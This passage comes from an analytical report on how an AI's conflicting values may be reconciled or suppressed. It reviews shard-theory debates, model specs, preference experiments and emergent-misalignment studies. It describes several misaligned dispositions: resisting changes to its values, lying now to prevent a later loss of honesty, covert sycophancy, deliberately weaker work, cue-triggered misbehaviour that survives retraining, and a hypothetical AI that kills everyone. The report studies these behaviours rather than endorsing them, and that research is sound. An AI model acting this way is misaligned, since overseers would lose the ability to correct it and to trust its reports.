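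Once the AI understands its own training, it tries to avoid changes that would make it care less about diamonds. It also risks what Turner calls an "internal coup", in which some shards push for a quick self-modification that would strengthen them at the expense of the rest. If it gets past this stage, the shards reach a "values handshake". Before the handshake, the AI might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss its only chance to acquire a hundred more. It could have acquired the hundred first and looked at the others later, so the shard for looking at diamonds and the shard for acquiring them both gain from a more consistent policy. The shards keep removing such waste until they settle into one stable utility function.

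This example is close to reconciliation, since neither shard has to give up anything it could have kept. But only shards active at the time take part in the handshake. The approval shard is active mainly near people, in situations like those of early training, and by the time of the handshake the AI has killed everyone. Turner aimed only to describe an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, and he says the deaths don't matter for that purpose, but they do matter for anyone who hopes a weak concern for people would survive such a process.

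Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that even the strong shard is safe. He argues that small differences in how a mind resolves its conflicts can greatly change what its shards become on reflection. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb that would kill as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of her. He also describes a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. After reflection, that person might keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

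Turner replied that an AI that chooses plans by how many diamonds they produce won't choose to stop producing diamonds. He thinks a value's strength is some evidence that it will survive, and that the enjoyment of mockery loses because other reflective values oppose it. Shards that compete only for resources could trade. For example, a diamond shard and a staple shard might each get the comets best suited to making its product.

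Turner's reply is fairly strong if the AI understands what it means by a diamond and already judges its plans by the number of diamonds. The reply is much weaker for values that don't guide planning. One commenter argued that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as one for doing science or gaining power, will have an advantage because the AI reflects by planning. He compared the others to his urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, which he plans around and doesn't regard as a moral value. He expected many safety properties to resemble these urges. If the trial AI has learned honesty as a reflex against writing false sentences, it may come to treat the reflex as an obstacle, much as people in Byrnes's account plan against the urges they disown.

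### Would concern for the future squash honesty?

In her December 2024 post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asks whether every sufficiently intelligent mind tends to become an agent with one fixed utility function. She suspects that there are several stable patterns, and that people and language models may partly copy whichever one they believe in. An economy might be another such pattern. It has no fixed goal, because its members' influence changes with their wealth, but it can still become more powerful over time.

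In the comments, Steven Byrnes considers a hypothesis about an agent that cares about both the distant future and acting virtuously. The hypothesis is that as the agent grows more intelligent and reflective, its concern for the future would "squash" its concern for virtue, even if it cared a lot about virtue at first and only a little about the future.

If an AI adds its values together, a weak concern could outweigh a strong one. Suppose the trial AI cares ten thousand times as much about making one honest report as about helping one future patient. It would still choose a lie that helped 20,000 patients. As the AI becomes more capable, it will find more plans with effects on that scale. But if it treats honesty as a limit on which plans it will consider, no number of patients can outweigh honesty.

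Byrnes has long been skeptical of the hypothesis and says he hasn't seen a great argument for it. He wasn't convinced by someone's suggestion that virtue and manipulation become fuzzy when a mind thinks hard about them, while the state of the future is easier to define. The trial AI is a reason to share his doubt, because "helping patients" is fuzzy too. The AI would have to decide how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and patients alive now against those not yet born.

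He argues that an agent can want anything it has a concept for, including following a norm or being a certain kind of person, and that many such wants are stable. Agents mostly modify themselves because they have planned to. An agent that cares about honesty will judge a plan to stop caring about honesty by its current preferences, so the plan will score badly.

This argument protects honesty only if the AI cares about its honesty in the future. If it only wants the sentence it is writing now to be true, it has no objection to a plan that would make it dishonest later. Another commenter pointed to a related imbalance, which is that goals about the future can reinforce themselves because they give an AI a reason to strengthen its pursuit of them. Byrnes thinks that Anthropic's training implicitly gives its models a preference for staying honest as well as for being honest now. That preference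 would help protect honesty from self-modification, but it could also give a model a reason to lie now to prevent a change that would make it less honest later.

Byrnes argues that endorsed desires tend to squash disowned ones. He also concedes that, other things being equal, an AI that cares only about making paperclips in the future will make more of them than an AI that also wants humans to remain in control. Salamon is less sure that the single-minded AI would do best. An agent that only wanted to map one branch of mathematics might get further by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. The researchers would have values that their creator didn't share.

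If Byrnes is right, an AI's reflection doesn't have to end with one value overriding the others. His concession about competition is more worrying, because an AI could keep a balanced set of values and still lose to an AI that never had such values.

### How an AI differs from a person in therapy

Self-editing probably makes suppression more likely. The doctor can ignore her guilt for a week, but it will return on Sunday evening, and each return gives her another chance to reconsider. An AI that could edit itself might block a value from affecting its decisions, or remove it completely. In Turner's story, the AI also uses self-editing for protection, by limiting how strongly each shard can activate. But the AI would choose those limits based on whichever values control its editing, so the limits could favor those values.

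Copying could make suppression less likely. Before changing its values, the trial AI could save a copy and later ask it whether it would have accepted the process. The doctor can only approximate this with a diary or a film of herself on an earlier evening. The AI could also have one copy examine honesty first and another examine patients' interests first, and compare the results. Turner's AI sets tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values drift. These precautions depend on whether the old copies have any say and on who defines drift, since a tripwire that checked only for concern about patients would not detect the loss of honesty.

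Copying might also help make agreements binding. One of Ngo's readers described how two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a successor and then give it their resources, so that neither had to trust the other's promises. Ngo replied that this works only if the AIs' goals are written explicitly in their code. If the successor were a neural network that nobody could interpret, neither AI would understand what was being built. An AI might also claim that it would be furious to get less than half of a cake, and then rebuild itself to make the claim true.

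Training from outside can remove a value or strengthen it. Therapy changes the doctor through conversations that she can end, while training adjusts a network whether or not the change is consistent with any of its values. Training may remove values that rarely affect behavior, such as concerns that matter only in emergencies, because a network without them is simpler and earns the same reward. But developers can also set up situations in which a neglected value matters and reward the AI for acting on it. Ngo adds that people could affect the bargaining between subagents without intervening. A subagent that shared human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did.

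Finally, an AI may have no lasting component that holds each of its values, and bargaining between values is hard to imagine without one. But this may also be true of people. According to *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), a human value isn't one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. Someone who meets an old friend may feel a rush of warmth that quickly fades, because the habits that once made up the friendship have gone. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate. Some of Ngo's readers doubt that a mind contains lasting subagents. One suggested that subagents overlap and share components, and a commenter who has worked in computational neuroscience argued that a person is a single agent that switches between goals, which compete for attention but don't act strategically against each other.

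If an AI's values are spread out like this, they are harder to suppress deliberately, because there is no single thing to switch off, but easier to lose by accident. Turner asks what would happen to an AI that thought it was a robot and wanted to be near diamonds, then discovered that it was running on a server farm. The desire might stop applying, even though no argument or competing value had overridden it. A therapist can ask the doctor to look for her drive towards research as a tightness in her jaw. Researchers would need a comparable way to find a value in a network before they could tell whether it had changed or disappeared.

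## What do language models do when their values conflict?

Researchers mostly study a language model's values by giving it two options that favor different values and recording which one it picks. The choice shows which value prevailed, but not whether the other value still influences the model, just as the doctor's calendar couldn't show whether she had reconciled her drives. An experiment provides evidence about integration only if it also checks for that influence, for example when the stakes change or after further training. Few of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this.

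### Conflicts in the developers' own rules

Developers write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for conflicts between the principles in these documents. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve its computing costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. On more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially in which value they favored.

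Three AI judges compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published Model Spec. In a random sample of scenarios, they found fault with all five models 1.1 percent of the time. The figure was 5.1 percent in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly with each other. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. For example, a request for risky information might come from a legitimate researcher. Refusing it conflicts with the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering it conflicts with the safety rules. But the judges agreed only moderately with each other, so some of these failures may come from how the judges read the rules.

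Models can disagree with each other without any of them being internally conflicted. One of the examples is more relevant to integration. A user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some also suggested other ways to stay safe. A bare refusal ignores the user's need, whereas the fuller answer addresses it without giving dangerous instructions. The judges rated both kinds of answer as equally compliant, so a model could follow the rules perfectly and still give helpfulness no weight when it conflicts with safety.

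Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on detailed rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which it endorses its core values after careful reflection and continues to examine them. It also wants to avoid Claude systematically suppressing or masking internal states, including any that conflict with the constitution. However, it wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even if Claude's other values seem to favor undermining it. Claude may object, but it isn't supposed to undermine oversight because of its objection. This is close to suppression, though it may be justified while nobody can check whether a model's values are good.

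Anthropic presents these as hopes. It acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the endorsement isn't strong evidence that the values are right. It also isn't strong evidence that Claude has reconciled conflicting values, because training that only replaced one value with another could produce the same endorsement.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this kind of training with the philosophical method. In its analogy, a model's outputs are its considered judgments and its learned policy is its set of principles. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, corresponds to testing the principles on hard cases. The comparison works fairly well for the repeated adjustments, but an important difference is that a model's developers usually decide what to revise when its output conflicts with the constitution, whereas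 the doctor decides for herself whether to revise her judgment or her principle.

### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models already have coherent value systems. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

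P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half. The scores explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences also became rarer with size, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

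One critic reran part of the experiment with the released code and found that this rate depended heavily on the wording. In the original prompt, the model chose which of two pieces of news it would prefer, such as news that some people had been saved, without being told that the people in the other option would die. The critic found a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life with this wording, and 1.7 when the prompt made explicit who would die. The study's lead author replied that the new wording described different states of the world, so one would expect different utilities. He also said that the rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

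The choices are too orderly to be random, but they don't seem to reflect one set of values that a model carries from one situation to the next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models responded coherently to the economic content of their options, but that irrelevant features, such as an option's position on the menu, also swayed them. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in surveys of models' cultural values, including in the assumption that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design. These findings show that models answer inconsistently, which can happen without any conflict between values. If the doctor always picked whichever Sunday plan came first on a list, that wouldn't be evidence that her drives conflicted.

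Perfect consistency wouldn't show integration either. A model that put honesty first in every choice would never have circular preferences, whether training had reconciled its other values with honesty or suppressed them.

### Preferences with something at stake

In most of these experiments, a model's answer has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, although training often rewards models for doing tedious work.

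In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. If we convert the reported ratings into probabilities, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 percent of the time. This figure is rough because models labeled the questions and often disagreed about the labels.

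The models' avoidance of awkward questions is relevant to integration because avoidance can be a sign of suppression. Developers want models to be honest, but training also rewards answers that people like. A model that avoids awkward questions never has to show whether it puts honesty or pleasing people first, so we would learn little from its honesty on the questions it does answer. But the experiment doesn't show why the models avoid these questions. They might be reluctant to hurt people or expect to answer other questions better.

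A drive also has to motivate action, and models' preferences may not always do so. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes, including numbers of lives saved in various countries, by each of seven models' preferences. The rankings predicted about 94 percent of choices that weren't used to make them. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told it that if its work was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low.

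Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work the models did for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the instructions urged them to make an effort. When success would fund something harmful, the models did worse work, which judges preferred to work with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time.

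So a model can rank one country's lives above another's without working any harder to save the lives it ranks higher. A conflict between two items in such a ranking may not be a conflict between drives. With harmful causes, however, a value did affect the work, even though no one had asked for lower quality. Aversion to harm is therefore a better candidate for a drive than most of the preferences in these rankings.

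### When a model can answer "it depends"

Forced choice also makes integration hard to study. The prompts in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) require a final choice between two options and forbid a model to offer a compromise or claim that both values are important. This can show which value a model sacrifices under pressure, but a model that had found a way to respect both would have to disobey the prompt to say so.

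*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in short and long answers. The short answers are responses to a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. If a model answers that she should, the method counts this as preferring values such as honesty, courage and love to independence and privacy. But a model might value privacy highly and still treat Emma's case as an exception.

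In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models don't have to choose between values. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48 percent of the time, and some did so every time. Excluding those answers made the two rankings agree much better for many models. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the dilemmas, many did so too often to produce a useful ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

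Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have weak, indeterminate or context-sensitive preferences. A person who has reconciled truthfulness and privacy would probably say "it depends" if asked which matters more, because she would want to know what was at stake. A model might say the same thing because it has no view, or because it was trained to avoid controversial questions. Researchers could distinguish these cases by varying the stakes. If a model would reveal a secret to prevent a death but not a mild embarrassment, both values have some influence. If it says "it depends" regardless of the details, probably neither value influences its answer.

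### Does training remove a disposition or hide it?

The experiments closest to this report's main worry concern emergent misalignment, in which narrow training can bring out broad unwanted behavior. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

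Mixing in good examples, or adding them afterwards, seems to remove this misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 percent. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates rose to 25 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for GPT-4.1. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rates were still 22 and 31 percent.

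The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be innocent. Another set of models learned from recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

Training a model on insecure code first and on good conversations afterwards is more like therapy, because it tries to change an existing disposition. After 10,000 good examples, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained cues related to code. A third method, inoculation prompting, adds a training instruction that presents the bad behavior as acceptable, so that the model won't learn it as part of its general character. Instructions of a similar form could later bring the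 behavior back, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs or on examples with reasoning usually left less misbehavior, but didn't eliminate it.

In these experiments, good behavior on ordinary questions was poor evidence that training had removed the bad disposition. The same caution applies to people in the stress test for suppression, and a changed format or topic seems to affect a model roughly as a tired evening affects the doctor. The developers were trying to eliminate a tendency to poison people, not reconcile it with other drives, and in these cases they didn't fully succeed.

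Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", or different characters for different cues, which would explain the results without a hidden drive to misbehave. In the recipe experiment, the model could have learned from the start to behave badly only around fish, with no bad disposition elsewhere for the safe recipes to suppress. Nothing in the results shows it trying to steer conversations toward the sea. Suppression is a more plausible explanation when the good examples come second, because the model misbehaved broadly before its misbehavior became conditional. The methods often end misbehavior on ordinary questions and can make it rarer even when cues are present. The experiments were small and artificial, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

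Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before narrow fine-tuning, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that narrow training partly draws on something already in the model, though the prediction doesn't show what that is. They also varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad damage, but found no strong example.

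### Can developers train a model to be more coherent?

The simplest method is to remind a model of its own values. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This helped a few models, but many chose less in line with their ranking than before, and the Claude models consistently did worse. Earlier work that they cite found an improvement of about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six. Putting a list of priorities in the instructions doesn't seem to be enough to settle a conflict.

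Training can go further, letting developers install an orderly set of preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained an open-source model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and recovered that attitude accurately from the model's choices on menus it had never seen. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new scenarios as well. Neither study shows what happened to the model's earlier preferences, and the work on conditional misalignment suggests that they may remain.

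An informal proposal is to train a model to process different wordings of the same question in the same way, then check whether it also becomes harder to trick into breaking its rules. This could remove many of the inconsistencies that critics of *Utility Engineering* point to. It would not resolve real conflicts between values, because a model can consistently give up privacy for truthfulness however the question is worded. Long tasks may also produce some coherence without special training, since a model that keeps reversing its decisions can't finish them. But a model could pursue one aim steadily through one task and a conflicting aim through the next.

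Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose a system that would detect when improving one value makes another worse, then check whether better measurement would end the conflict. If so, engineers should fix the measurement. If not, the system should apply an explicit rule, tell the user what it traded off, and keep a record. These two cases are similar to drives that conflict over facts and drives that have different goals.

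For conflicts of the second kind, the system would score each action under several moral views, weight the scores by its confidence in each view, and choose the action with the highest total. Hughes and Nguyen say that lowering its confidence in one view from 90 to 70 percent can change a blunt medical answer into a gentle one. But the outcome depends on how the system scales the scores. Hughes and Nguyen suggest stretching each view's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the available actions. With only two possible answers, one would then score 1 and the other 0 under each view, so the view held with 70 percent confidence would still determine the choice and the answer would stay blunt. The doctor had the same difficulty with scaling when she tried to compare an hour of rest with an hour of research.

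The proposal has no measured results yet. Its most useful idea for this question is to separate evidence about a model's outputs from evidence about how it reached them. A model can describe a sensible trade-off that it never made. A thoughtful answer would therefore be weaker evidence that the model has integrated its values than a record of which rule it applied and whether it applies the same rule when the details change slightly.

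### Do values drift when a model reflects?

Systematization is a theory of how values might change as a mind tries to make them fit together. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this kind of change. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in nine runs each, and the researchers sorted the values in the first and final versions into 21 groups. Pairs of final versions by the same model had about 59 percent of their combined value terms in common, compared with 48 percent for pairs by different models.

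The endpoint therefore depends partly on the model, but the same model can also reach different endpoints. This fits the idea that reflection has several possible endpoints. However, the models changed only their instructions, not their underlying networks, and a value that disappears from the instructions can still influence the model. The study partly addressed this problem by separating values that a model embraced from those it listed only as directives.

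*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models characters with assigned values and had the characters talk to each other. With GPT-4o, only 1.9 percent of the characters drifted by the strict measure, which compared their first two conversations with the whole history. Yet across all models, the final mix of values differed from the assigned one, and some rare combinations became much more common. Much of the change must have come before the comparison began. These were roles, not the models' own values, but the result is a warning about baselines. If a model loses a value at the start of reflection, later comparisons with an early version won't detect the loss.

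*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks a model's values during training. It defines the model's value on a topic as how likely its answers are to take each stance, such as supporting immigration. This measure can detect a change of position, but it can't show whether the model has changed its view or learned to keep quiet about it.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of strong preferences, although this doesn't show that they would resist one in practice. The question is a crude version of the consent test because it covers the result but not the process. Researchers could improve the test by giving a model its original instructions, showing it how a later version came to rewrite them, and asking whether it would have agreed to that process. They should also give both versions the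 same awkward questions, since the final instructions may still praise honesty after the model has stopped telling people what they don't want to hear.
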